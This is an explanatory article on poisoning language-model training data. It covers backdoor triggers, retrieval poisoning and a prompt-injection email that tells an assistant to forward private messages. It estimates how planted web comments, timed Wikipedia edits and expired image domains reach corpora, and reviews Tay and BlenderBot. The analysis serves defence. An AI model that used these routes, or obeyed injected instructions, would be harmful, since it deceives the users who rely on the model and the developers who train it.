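# Training data poisoning in language models: access paths, real-world incidents and the evidence on how common it is

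## What counts as poisoning a language model's training data

Training data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering examples in the data a language model learns from, so that the trained model behaves as the poisoner wants. A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text, and it gets most of its abilities from the examples it trained on. Someone who changes those examples can in principle change the model without touching its code or breaking into the company that built it. People also use "poisoning" for other cases in which bad material on the web leads a chatbot to give a bad answer, and some of these don't involve training.

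### How a model is trained and where the data come from

Language models are trained in stages. In the first and largest, pretraining, the model processes an enormous collection of documents, its corpus, and adjusts its internal numbers, the weights, to get better at predicting the next token (a unit of text, about three quarters of an English word). Nobody has to label the documents, because the text itself contains the right answer. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks issued by the US standards institute NIST, cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights would need about 11 trillion tokens to make the best use of its computing power. No company could commission or read that much writing, so developers scrape a great deal of it from the internet.

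A pretrained model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training turns it into a useful assistant, using much smaller and more carefully chosen datasets than pretraining. OpenAI's InstructGPT, which Vassilev and colleagues use as their example, went through three steps. First, people wrote good answers to sample requests, and the model learned to imitate them. Next, people compared alternative answers, and a second model, called the reward model, learned to predict which ones they would prefer. Finally, the main model generated its own answers, and reinforcement learning pushed it towards those the reward model scored highly. Because post-training datasets are smaller, a single bad example makes up a far larger share of the data than it would in pretraining.

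Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists the kinds of data used to train a recent commercial model. Pretraining used public web documents, code, images, audio and video. Post-training used sample instructions with answers, material for reinforcement learning, and human preferences. The data came from Google's crawlers (programs that visit web pages and copy them), public datasets, licensed sources, users of Google's products, Google's own staff, and other AI models. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), a disclosure for the European Union, specifies that the user data include people's chats with the Gemini apps. Later models in the family, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, build on Gemini 3 Pro, so they start from whatever it learned.

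Before training, developers remove duplicates from the raw material and filter out pages they judge harmful, irrelevant or badly written, a process called data curation. They also stop collecting data at some point before release. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, came out in November 2025 with a knowledge cutoff of January 2025. Similarly, developers normally can't use what people type into a chatbot until they train a later version. A few systems have learned from their users while in service, and the best-known attempt is Microsoft's Twitter chatbot Tay, in 2016.

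### Three conditions

Training data poisoning, in the strict sense, occurs when material meant to influence a model enters its training data and the model changes by learning from it.

Poisoning requires secrecy as well as intent, since every developer chooses data to influence its own model. It is done without the knowledge of the developer, usually, or sometimes of the people who will later use the model. The poisoner need not have a particular model in mind. Writers with two audiences are harder to classify. A marketer who fills the web with praise for a product wants customers to read it and search engines to rank it, and may or may not have thought about chatbots. Outsiders can only guess unless the marketer left a written plan or boasted about it.

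The requirement that the model actually change is stricter than common usage in computer security. Vassilev and colleagues define data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data, and their definition doesn't require the attack to work. That suits a catalogue of attacks, which should include failed ones. It is much less suited to a count of real incidents, which needs to distinguish an attempt, such as a page written to mislead a model but never collected by any developer, from a model that has learned the false claim.

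Poisoners have several aims, of which researchers have studied backdoors the most. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a certain trigger, such as an odd word or string. The AI company Anthropic gives the example of a model that leaks sensitive data when a request contains the trigger and otherwise works normally. A backdoor can also make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. Other poisoners want to give the model a false belief, such as that a certain event never happened, or a preference, such as for one brand of software. This needs no secret trigger, because the subject itself sets off the behaviour. A third aim is general degradation, which means making the model worse for everyone, out of protest or to hurt a competitor. These aims can be combined. In Anthropic's experiments, the poison used a backdoor to degrade the models'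 output, making them produce gibberish only after a trigger.

### Neighbouring problems

Retrieval poisoning is the attack that people most easily mistake for training data poisoning. Many chatbots use a search system to find relevant pages or documents, then base their replies on them. Someone who plants a false document where the system searches, such as a forged price list in the files a shop's help assistant consults, can steer the reply without changing the model's weights. Vassilev and colleagues report research in which one carefully made document in such a database let an attacker achieve several different malicious goals. Removing the document ends its effect, whereas undoing what a model has learned from poisoned training data takes retraining or further training.

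Prompt injection also happens while a model is in use, but it works by giving the model commands. Language models receive their instructions and the material they work on as text through the same channel, and cannot reliably distinguish the two. An attacker can therefore send an email containing instructions for the recipient's AI assistant to forward private messages to the attacker's address. The boundary with retrieval poisoning is not sharp. Vassilev and colleagues classify the poisoning of a search database as "indirect prompt injection", since in both cases a third party controls something the model reads while it is working.

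Editing a model's weights directly changes the model without using any training examples, so it is not data poisoning. Someone might download an openly released model, alter its weights so that it names the wrong capital for one country, and upload the result under a trustworthy-looking name. NIST calls this model poisoning, a term that also covers tampering with the training process itself. If that person had instead produced the wrong answer by training the model further on false examples, it would count as data poisoning, and the victims would be the people who download the model.

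Malware in a model file is an ordinary computer security problem. A file that copies the user's passwords as soon as a program loads it is dangerous even if the model inside gives faultless answers.

Accidental contamination doesn't count as poisoning because nobody intends to influence a model. Suppose a forum user posts a joke about the health benefits of eating rocks, a crawler copies the forum, and a model trained on the copy later offers the joke as dietary advice. The model has learned something false, but the user wasn't targeting a model, and Vassilev and colleagues exclude this kind of ordinary inaccuracy from their subject. In an interview for Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, the BBC reporter Thomas Germain recalled a well-known episode in which Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, recommended using glue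 to stop cheese sliding off a pizza and eating a small daily ration of rocks. By his account, the summaries were pulling such things from all over the internet. If so, the episode falls outside the definition both because it was accidental and because the errors came from retrieval rather than training data.

### The hot-dog article

An article by Germain is the best test of the definition. In February 2026 he spent twenty minutes writing "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" for his personal website. It described competitive hot-dog eating as a popular hobby among technology reporters and ranked them by their results at a nonexistent championship in South Dakota. Germain put himself first, with 7.5 hot dogs, above some invented reporters and some real ones who had given permission. Within 24 hours Google's AI Overviews, its Gemini app and OpenAI's ChatGPT were all repeating the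 ranking when asked, while Anthropic's Claude did not. Germain then reported this for the BBC.

Others soon described it as an attack on training. In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) introduced a long quotation from Germain's report with "All it takes to poison AI training data is to create a website". Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* attributed the result to companies apparently scraping the web for new information and "feeding it into the model without any ...".

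Germain clearly meant to influence AI systems, and their answers changed. But there is no sign that the article entered training data, and the dates are strong evidence against it. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a cutoff of January 2025, about a year before Germain wrote the article. For ChatGPT, OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 Chat* gives a cutoff of 31 August 2025, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) is dated 11 December, also well before the article. No public record shows exactly which model versions answered Germain, and Google reserves the right to update its models after the cutoff. Still, the gap between cutoff and release was ten months for Gemini 3 Pro and more than three for GPT-5.2. For their systems to learn the ranking through training, both companies would have had to collect and curate the data, train on it and release the updated models within a single day.

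The chatbots' answers fit live search much better. Sometimes they added that the ranking might be a joke. Germain edited the page to say that it was not satire, and he found that for a while afterwards the chatbots seemed to treat the claim more seriously, which makes sense if they were reading the current version. During the Scientific American interview, the host searched for another of Germain's inventions, a list of traffic police who excel at hula-hooping, and saw the AI Overview draw on Germain's website. Gizmodo found soon afterwards that Google's summary no longer named any champion and that ChatGPT, when pressed, dismissed the claim and linked to Germain's page. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider tried to take the title with a rival article and failed. Germain attributed this mainly to search ranking, because his page had a BBC report and several blog posts behind it. Less than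 four hours after Schneier's post went up, a reader commented with an answer from the chatbot Grok that recounted the hoax and mentioned Schneier's blog among those that had covered it.

The hot-dog article is therefore retrieval poisoning, and Google has since treated the problem as one of search, too. *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Google's definition of spam in web search now includes attempts to manipulate the generative AI responses there, though the company maintains that the wording only clarifies existing rules. Whether an attack is retrieval poisoning or training data poisoning affects who can fix it and how fast, but retrieval poisoning can still do harm. In one of the commercial examples Germain found, a brand of cannabis gummies had got an AI tool to describe its products as free from side effects.

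The classification could also change for a future model. The article and the coverage of it are on the open web, and a developer may already have collected them for a later training run. If a later model names Germain as champion with search switched off, it will have learned the claim in training. Much of the coverage explains that the claim was a hoax, though, so a model is perhaps more likely to learn that instead.

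### Five levels of evidence

A poisoning incident can stop at any point between someone planting a web page and a person being injured, so it helps to ask how far each case has been shown to go.

| Level | What has to be shown | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted | Someone made or placed material in order to influence a model | The material, with a plan, a boast or instructions to others |
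| Collected | A developer or dataset builder copied it for possible training | A copy in a crawl archive or a dataset |
| Trained on | It survived curation and a model learned from it | The developer's records, or a search of the finished corpus |
| Changed behaviour | The model acts differently because of it | Comparison with a model trained without it, with search switched off |
| Caused harm | Somebody suffered from the changed behaviour | A loss that leads back to a particular answer |

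Each of these steps can fail even when the one before it succeeds. Anthropic's researchers think that attackers are limited mainly by the difficulty of getting their text into a training set, and less by how many examples they can write. A filter for duplicates or quality may remove text that a crawler has copied. Training on poisoned text may not have an effect the attacker can use. In Anthropic's experiments, 250 poisoned documents produced a reliable backdoor, but 100 did not. Even a working backdoor does no harm if nobody types its trigger.

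Reports nevertheless tend to place a case one level or more too high, largely because some levels are easier to see than others. Anyone can see the planted page and the chatbot's answer, but the stages in between happen inside companies. Few developers of large models publish key details of their data, as Vassilev and colleagues point out, and even an official disclosure may not help. The European Union's form has a box for the most relevant domain names that a developer has crawled. Google entered "publicly available websites across educational, government, legal, and research sectors" and named no domains. When a chatbot's answer matches a planted page, observers naturally assume that the model was trained on the page, although search could explain the match equally well, as could coincidence if the same claim was already circulating elsewhere.

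Similarly, a technology company's crawler appearing in a site's server logs shows that someone copied a page, but not that a model was trained on it. Google's crawlers, for example, also build its search index and serve other products, and publishers can use a setting called Google-Extended to refuse to let their pages be used to train Gemini.

Claims also lose their qualifications as people repeat them. Anthropic wrote that anyone can publish text that "might eventually end up in a model's training data", but a short headline would leave out both "might" and "eventually". People who have tried to poison a model have reasons to say it worked, and sometimes so do people who sell protection against poisoning.

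Investigators need not work through the levels in order from the top of the table. They can start from a strange answer and look for the text behind it. If the model gives that answer without search, and the wording is peculiar enough, they can make a fair case, without seeing the corpus, that the model was trained on that text. But they still have to ask whether the text was used in training. By this measure, Germain's article is at the first level. It does not reach the fourth because the answers changed without any change to a model.

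### Two ways in

Material reaches training data by two main paths. Outsiders can write to the sources that developers collect from, mainly web pages and public code, but also conversations with chatbots and users' ratings of answers. Employees, contractors who write or grade examples, companies that supply datasets, and intruders with stolen credentials can use the developer's own pipeline. Far more people can use the open web, and an attempt takes only a page of text, but they usually can't learn whether a crawler collected the page, whether a filter removed it, or which model was trained on it. Someone inside can put an example straight into a small post-training set and check that it is there. Developers often deliberately gather human preferences from large numbers of people, which gives each of those outsiders a narrow kind of inside access.

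## How text from the open web gets into training data

Few pages on the open web end up in a language model's training data. The chance that a planted text does, called its inclusion probability, largely determines how much work an outsider would have to do to poison a model. Researchers have only recently begun to measure it.

### From web page to corpus

Many large text corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive that releases copies of web pages in regular batches. Its crawler requests a page and stores the code the server returns. It does not run the scripts in that code, so the stored copy lacks anything a script would add in a visitor's browser. Some sites block crawlers. AI companies also run their own crawlers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, a study of people who try to obstruct AI training, that the companies do not publish what these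 crawlers fetch or store.

The later steps are easiest to follow in *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute is a research non-profit that releases its training data along with its models. The Olmo team began with 104 batches of Common Crawl, running through the end of 2024, and counted the remaining documents along the way.

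| Step | What it removes | Web documents left |
|---|---|---|
| Text extraction | Page code, menus and similar clutter | 252.6 billion |
| Rule-based and language filters | Spam and adult sites, pages of unsuitable length, pages full of symbols or repetition, pages not in English | 38.8 billion |
| Exact deduplication | Identical copies | 12.8 billion |
| Near-duplicate removal | Copies that differ only in details such as a header | 9.8 billion |
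| Removal of repeated passages | Standard text that recurs across pages | 9.7 billion |
| Selection by quality and topic | Mainly pages with low quality scores | 3.15 billion |

The rule-based filters are simple tests that a computer can apply billions of times. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) reports how much of a Common Crawl sample remained after some of these filters were applied separately. An English-only filter kept 28.2% of the text, a repetition filter kept 45.3%, and a filter requiring each page to contain a couple of very common English words kept 50.4%. The full pipeline behind DCLM-Baseline, a widely used open corpus, kept 2.1%.

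Deduplication removed three quarters of the Olmo team's remaining documents, because crawlers revisit the same pages and websites copy one another. It keeps one copy of each text, so it limits how often a planted text appears in the corpus but doesn't keep it out.

Finally, the team scored every page with a quality classifier, a small program they had trained to tell helpful explanations and chatbot conversations from ordinary web text. They used the scores and each page's topic to choose the final mixture, and they repeated some of the best-scoring pages. A planted page could therefore appear several times in the training data if it scored highly.

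About one in eighty of the starting documents reached the final mixture. A page of English text that isn't a copy has a better chance, because many of the discarded documents were duplicates or in other languages.

None of these steps checks whether a page is true. Zhang and colleagues tested this with the output of a service that feeds deliberately faulty text and code to crawlers. They read 322 samples and found an error in 68%. They then ran the service's text through their own reconstructions of three public pipelines, alongside an unfiltered sample of Common Crawl.

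| Pipeline | Faulty text kept | Unfiltered Common Crawl kept |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | 50.8% | 15.3% |
| FineWeb | 13.0% | 8.7% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 0.1% | 0.2% |

The faulty text passed the filters more often than the average page in two of the pipelines because most of the Common Crawl sample was not in English. A single formatting rule removed most of the faulty text that failed, and it removed genuine technical documentation even more often. Code passed at a higher rate than text. The filters for StarCoder2, a model trained on public code, passed 93.6% of the service's code and 95.0% of real code from the hosting site GitHub. Someone would first have to upload the faulty code to such a site, which the researchers did not do.

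Developers may also come to filter less. Mohri and colleagues trained models of various sizes on filtered and unfiltered text, and found that large enough models, trained for long enough, predicted text best when they had learned from the unfiltered version. The researchers estimate that this could hold for a pool of 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl once developers use about 10^30 arithmetic operations for training. By the usual rule of thumb, that is roughly a million times what the largest Olmo 3 model took to pretrain, so developers will not abandon filters soon. The experiments measured how well models predict text, not whether they learn false claims. Mohri and colleagues acknowledge that false content that looks like good writing could still do harm, though they did not find large amounts of it in Common Crawl.

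Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in a cleaner style. Wang and Renda (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, call such rewrites "now a standard ingredient of pretraining corpora". *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) introduced one example, FinePhrase, a collection of 486 billion tokens of rewritten text.

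### Expired domains and timed Wikipedia edits

Much of the early research on poisoning assumed that an attacker could get examples into a training set and studied the effects. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an attacker could get them there, both of which exploit the delay between someone checking web content and someone copying it for training.

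The first concerned collections of captioned images, which developers use to train models that connect pictures with words. Because of storage, privacy and copyright concerns, the makers of these collections published lists of web addresses and captions instead of the images. Users downloaded the images themselves, sometimes years later, when some of the domain names had expired. Anyone who bought one of those domains could put a different picture at the listed address, and it would be paired with the original caption.

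Carlini and colleagues found that in 2023 an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, a popular image collection, by buying expired domains for $60 a year. That share is about 40,000 images. To see whether people still downloaded these collections, the researchers bought some of the expired domains, answered every request with an error message, and logged the traffic. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

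They also looked for signs that somebody had already done it, by searching two of the collections for domains where both the owner and the images had changed since publication. They found one, which belonged to a domain name trader who used it to show advertisements.

The remedy is to publish a cryptographic hash of each image, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. Six collections now do so, and the most popular download tool can check the hashes. The check also rejects images that have only been resized or saved again. Of the 3.3 million images in one collection from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. Many users would rather have the extra images, so the makers of LAION-400M left the check optional. Three collections released after the researchers first described the attack had no hashes. Text corpora built from Common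 Crawl do not have this weakness, because Common Crawl stores the pages themselves.

The second method targeted Wikipedia. Volunteers undo most vandalism there quickly, but developers train on periodic snapshots, not the live site. A malicious edit captured in a snapshot stays there even if a volunteer reverses it a few minutes later. Wikipedia made its snapshots on known dates and copied the articles in a regular order, so Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within about half an hour when a given article would be copied. In 18 months of editing records, about a third of reversals took more than an hour. Using these records and their timing predictions, the researchers estimated that an attacker could have got malicious edits into 6.5% of English articles. In 35 other languages, the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%.

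The researchers made no edits themselves. They called their calculation conservative, but also thought a real attacker would probably fall short of these percentages, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks vandals' IP addresses.

How much this matters depends on the corpus. Wikipedia supplied more than 75% of the words used to train BERT, an influential 2018 language model. Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks made up only 0.067% of the pool of documents that the Olmo team collected, and 0.04% of the tokens in the final mixture. The team's copy dated from March 2023, so a later edit could not have reached Olmo 3 by this route, but a malicious edit captured in that copy could have stayed in the data for the two and a half years until the model came out.

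Carlini and colleagues told Wikipedia about the problem and suggested two fixes: copying the articles in random order, and holding each snapshot back while trusted editors' corrections came in. They estimated that allowing a day for corrections, instead of five minutes, would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%.

Wikipedia has since changed its snapshots, but not in either of these ways, as far as its public records show. According to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), snapshots now come out once a month instead of twice, which halves the opportunities for poisoning. The foundation's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* (2025) records that its new export system also supplies checksums. Users can use these to confirm that they received the file the foundation made,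 but not to protect against an edit that was already in the article when the foundation copied it. The foundation's engineers also said they had no plan to retire the older system's file of current articles.

Common Crawl is harder to protect than an image collection or Wikipedia. Carlini and colleagues explain that it has no trusted original to compare a page with and no editors who review changes, and that a legitimate website may completely rewrite a page between crawls.

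### Comments on other people's pages

Wikipedia is a tiny part of a modern corpus, and expired domains matter mainly for images, but comment sections are found all over the web. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability that a planted comment ends up in training data by breaking it into three parts: whether a page has comments, whether text extraction keeps them, and whether the page then passes filtering.

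Researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 batch of Common Crawl and detected comments on 3.4%. To avoid posting anything on real websites, they worked with the stored copies and replaced the existing comments with planted ones, short questions and answers averaging 37.5 words. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments.

The researchers then applied the Olmo 3 filters. The rule-based filters kept 28.8% of the pages, the English filters kept 40.4% of those, and the quality classifier kept 47.1% of what was left, leaving 5.5% of the pages. Removing duplicate documents made no difference. These losses look realistic, since the rule-based and English filters together kept about 12% of the comment pages, compared with 15% of the documents in the Olmo team's own work.

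Multiplying the three parts gives the inclusion probability:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

That is about 0.13%, or one page in 740. The introduction to the paper gives 0.15%, but 0.13% is what the measurements come to.

Whether a planted comment survived filtering depended mostly on the page around it. The filters kept 7.2% of pages with their original comments, not much more than the 5.5% they kept with planted ones. Having a language model revise the planted comments over several rounds did not significantly improve survival. The filters score whole documents, so a few sentences at the bottom of a long page have little effect on the result. An attacker therefore has little control over whether a comment gets through, but the filters are also poorly suited to catching it.

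In Anthropic's experiments, 250 poisoned documents were enough to poison a model. If 0.13% of attempts succeeded, an attacker would need to try about 186,000 pages picked at random from Common Crawl to get that many into a corpus. They would post comments on only about 6,300 of those pages, because the rest wouldn't have comments. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million pages, to allow for a lower inclusion probability, and consider this feasible for someone with automated tools.

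The researchers compare their 0.13% with Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the Olmo team's documents, and conclude that comments could affect more of a corpus than all of Wikipedia. However, the first figure is the chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds, while the second is a share of the documents collected. Comments would reach that scale only if an attacker posted on every page in Common Crawl that accepts them. The comparison does show that the web offers far more places to plant text than Wikipedia does.

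A single web comment and a single Wikipedia edit have similar odds of success. A comment on a page that accepts it has about a 4% chance of reaching the corpus, while a well-timed edit has a 6.5% chance of reaching a Wikipedia snapshot. The edit then enters training data only if a developer uses that month's snapshot.

Developers could reduce the risk by handling comments separately from the rest of a page. The simplest way is to strip them out before training, though that would also lose useful discussion. Graf and colleagues suggest milder measures, such as giving less weight to pages where anyone can post and flagging pages where new comments have appeared since the last crawl. Website owners can require accounts, limit how fast people post, and moderate comments. WordPress, a system for running websites, accounts for about 85% of the pages with comments, so better protection there would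 help considerably.

### Why advertisements fail

Graf and colleagues found that buying advertisements does not work as a way to get text into Common Crawl, even though an automated exchange can place an advertiser's text on thousands of other people's pages. When a server sends out a page, the advertising slots usually contain only a script that requests an advertisement from the exchange once the page has opened in a visitor's browser. Common Crawl never runs these scripts. The researchers found no text advertisements among more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages.

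Some other crawlers do run scripts, so the researchers opened 10,000 pages in a browser that ran them. Most ad slots then filled, but typically with a separate page inside a frame. Browsers prevent the surrounding page from reading such a frame, so the advertisement's text never became part of the page's own text. About 6% of the slots did contain readable text, but advertisers wrote none of it. It consisted of Google's automatic topic suggestions and stray code.

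The study did not cover sponsored articles or other advertisements that publishers put on their pages themselves. A crawler can read those like any other text, but placing them in large numbers is hard because the publisher must agree to each one.

### Why false claims survive rewriting

Rewriting pages with another model removes some kinds of poison much better than others. Graf and colleagues put four kinds of poison into pages that had already passed the filters, then had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini paraphrase the pages in the style of Wikipedia.

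| Planted material | What had to survive | Pages where it survived |
|---|---|---|
| A claim that one company or product is better than another | The claim | 65.3% |
| A harmful answer with a trigger | The trigger | 6.7% |
| Random characters after a trigger | The trigger and the characters | 1.2% |
| A question repeated word for word after a trigger | The repetition | 1.0% |

Paraphrasing keeps a text's meaning but changes its wording. GPT-4o-mini was not told to check facts, so it usually restated false claims in better English. A string of random characters has no meaning, so the model had nothing to restate. In examples with both a harmful answer and a trigger, the answer's content survived in 70.0% of pages but the trigger mostly disappeared, which usually left harmful text without a backdoor.

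Rewriting is therefore a fairly good defence against backdoors that depend on odd strings, but a poor one against false beliefs. It would lower a planted claim's probability of inclusion from 0.13% to about 0.09%. It protects against backdoors only where the rewritten page replaces the original, and developers often train on a mixture of rewritten and original text.

### How far the estimate reaches

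The 0.13% figure comes from a simulation of one open pipeline. Its weakest part is probably the estimate that 3.4% of pages have comments. The researchers counted every page on which they detected comments, but some of those pages will have closed their discussions, and others use spam filters or moderators that do not show up in a stored copy. The simulation replaced existing comments with planted ones, so it did not account for any of these obstacles.

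In an appendix to the study, just under a quarter of the pages with comments had forms that accept comments without an account. The appendix's page totals are inconsistent with the main sample, so this proportion is only a rough guide. If an attacker could use only those forms, the inclusion probability would drop to about 0.03%, and getting 250 documents included would take roughly 800,000 pages.

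The effect of filtering is also uncertain because it depends heavily on the pipeline. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, one pipeline kept half of the faulty text and another kept a thousandth. Nobody outside the large AI companies knows how these companies filter. They may already strip out comments, or their crawlers may cover a different part of the web. The estimate is for English, and Graf and colleagues expect smaller languages to be easier to attack because there is less genuine text to compete with.

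Some evidence comes from real web data rather than simulations. Zhang and colleagues searched Common Crawl for the output of tools meant to obstruct AI crawlers, and found 564 different documents in the batches from the first half of 2026. One of these tools, Nepenthes, traps crawlers in an endless maze of computer-generated nonsense. Common Crawl had stored 36 pages from the maze in the two batches they checked. They also searched part of FineWeb, a finished corpus that anyone can download, and found one of the 36 pages there, with a timestamp that matched Common Crawl's copy to the second.

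The single page also matches the prediction from their reconstruction of the FineWeb filters, which kept 3% of the stored maze pages. This supports using simulated filters to estimate what happens to real pages, at least for an open pipeline. It is not evidence about comments, because the maze belonged to the tool's developer, who needed nobody's permission to publish there. Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on the page, and one page of nonsense among more than 443 million documents would be unlikely to noticeably affect one.

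## Learning from users: the Tay chatbot and later systems

Someone who plants text on the web depends on a crawler to copy it, but a chatbot's users send their text directly to the company that runs the chatbot. The company then decides whether to train on that text.

Users' conversations and ratings can become training data in four ways. A few systems learn as people talk to them. More commonly, a company stores conversations and uses some of them to train a later version. It can also collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and train the next version to produce more of the kinds of answers users liked. Finally, people and companies upload collections of conversations and ratings to public hubs such as Hugging Face, where any developer can download them for training.

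### Tay on Twitter

Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016. The chatbot imitated the style of a 19-year-old American and replied to people who tweeted at it. Some users immediately tried to make it post offensive material, and within hours it was producing racist and sexist messages. Microsoft deleted many of them, then took the account offline about 16 hours after launch. By then Tay had tweeted more than 96,000 times.

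Many of Tay's worst posts came from users telling it to "repeat after me", which made it post their next words under its own name.

On Thursday a Microsoft spokesperson blamed the episode on "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills", according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. On Friday Peter Lee, who ran Microsoft Research, apologised in a blog post, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). He attributed the tweets to a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had "exploited a vulnerability in Tay", and said that Tay would return only when Microsoft could better anticipate malicious intent. Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online five days later during testing. Tay tweeted about smoking cannabis in front of the police and got stuck repeating one message several times a second, and Microsoft took it down again.

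"Commenting skills" and "a vulnerability" could each describe either a badly designed repeat function or a system that learned from abuse. The idea that Tay learned from its users came largely from its publicity and the press. Fortune's *Microsoft’s Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* (Ingram, 2016) called it an experiment in "real-time machine learning". Tay's website promised that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*, but the same sentence said this would make the experience more personal for the user. A chatbot can personalise its replies by keeping notes on each user, without changing how it answers anyone else.

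### Did Tay learn from the abuse?

The users who abused Tay clearly meant to influence it, but the case counts as poisoning only if their messages also entered its training data and changed the model.

In the "repeat after me" posts, Tay copied text that a user had just supplied, which is closer to prompt injection than to poisoning. Nobody outside Microsoft knows whether its engineers built the repeat function or Tay picked it up from users. Even if Tay had picked it up, repeating a slur on command would not show that it had learned to use the slur unprompted.

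Some of Tay's other posts do suggest that it learned from users. When a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered "It was made up". It could have learned this from users earlier in the day, but the claim could also have been in the text Microsoft used to build Tay. Or Tay could have searched a store of past messages for one that fitted the question, as many chatbots of the time did. If that store included new tweets, users could have corrupted Tay's answers without any training, which would make this a case of retrieval poisoning.

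People at Microsoft had probably also written some of the replies. Tay gave safe, prepared answers about certain sensitive subjects, and journalists noticed a series of nearly identical tweets condemning Gamergate, an online harassment campaign. On the day of the shutdown, Tay also tweeted "i love feminism now". Because the tweets had so many possible origins, they aren't enough on their own to show what Tay had learned.

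Microsoft could have settled whether Tay learned from the abuse by using a new account to ask the same questions of saved copies from before and after it. It has never published such a comparison. It has also not disclosed how Tay worked, exactly what the vulnerability was, or whether one user's messages could change the replies another user received.

Tay counts as a case of attempted data poisoning. Microsoft's servers certainly received the hostile messages, but nobody has shown that Tay trained on them. Its offensive tweets are not proof that it did, because a bot that only echoed its users could have been just as offensive.

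Security catalogues list Tay as a poisoning case, and it may have been one, but it is weak evidence about current language models. Microsoft built Tay before the transformer, the design that today's models use, was introduced in 2017. If Tay did learn from users, it did so within hours and with little or no curation. The episode is better evidence that some users will start abusing a public chatbot almost at once, which later developers planned for.

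### How Meta handled hostile users

In August 2022 Meta opened BlenderBot 3, a chatbot built on a modern language model with 175 billion weights, to adults in the United States. Meta intended to improve it by training on its conversations. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites Tay as an example of what hostile users can do. The paper describes the system as learning continually, but adds in a footnote that training would take place in "successive large batches" and that "the model is not updated online". Users' messages therefore could not change the model immediately, and the team had time to remove bad material before training.

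While people chatted, a separate program checked their messages and BlenderBot's replies, and changed the subject if either looked unsafe. Users could rate each reply, and those who clicked thumbs-down could choose a reason, such as "off topic" or "rude". Hostile users could also misuse the ratings by approving offensive replies.

Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, tested ways of removing such users' contributions. They simulated small groups of people who labelled messages as safe or unsafe, then trained a classifier on 200 of those messages. Their filters trained classifiers on part of the data and used them to check the labels in the rest. One filter dropped individual messages whose labels looked wrong. Another also dropped everything from users with too many suspicious labels. The table gives the share of messages that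 the final classifier got wrong.

| Simulated users | No filter | Suspect messages dropped | Suspect users dropped as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 4% | 5% | 5% |
| Half mislabel 80% of their messages | 31% | 19% | 12% |
| Half label everything unsafe | 22% | 21% | 10% |
| Half send only disguised abuse, labelled safe | 21% | 31% | 28% |

Looking at each user's whole record helped because trolls tend to be repeat offenders. But both filters made matters worse when the trolls sent only disguised abuse and labelled it safe. Just 29% of the messages the first filter dropped then came from trolls. The filters' classifiers had presumably learned from the trolls that such messages were safe, so they flagged honest labels as wrong. A deliberate poisoner would want to repeat one consistent falsehood, which is closer to what these trolls did than to clicking the wrong button for fun.

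Meta did train its next model, BlenderBot 3x, on conversations with real users. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) analysed 227,637 conversations from the first three and a half months. They classed a conversation as adversarial if a safety program had flagged more than 5% of its messages, a cut-off they acknowledged was fairly arbitrary. By this measure, 26% of the conversations were adversarial. Paid reviewers judged 23% of the human messages in the adversarial conversations inappropriate, compared with 5% in the others.

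Many hostile users still rated the bot honestly. In adversarial conversations, the reviewers approved of 81% of the replies that users had liked and 77% of unrated replies. The gap was wider in ordinary conversations, where the figures were 92% and 85%.

The team used the ratings to train a reward model. Removing users with suspicious records raised its accuracy only from 80.7% to 82.0%. Training it instead on the paid reviewers' judgements raised its accuracy to 88.8%, although there were only a quarter as many judgements as user ratings. For the main model, the team used a reward model trained on both sources and existing safety datasets. In experiments with a smaller version of BlenderBot, training it to imitate users' messages made its replies worse, while training it on its own past replies, scored by this reward model, made them much better. Reviewers rated 94.4% of BlenderBot 3x's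 replies as good, up from 85.3% for BlenderBot 3.

This is reasonable evidence that a developer can learn from the public even when many users are trolls. It doesn't show that the same methods would stop someone patiently trying to plant one false claim, because the team was mainly looking for toxic language and unreliable ratings.

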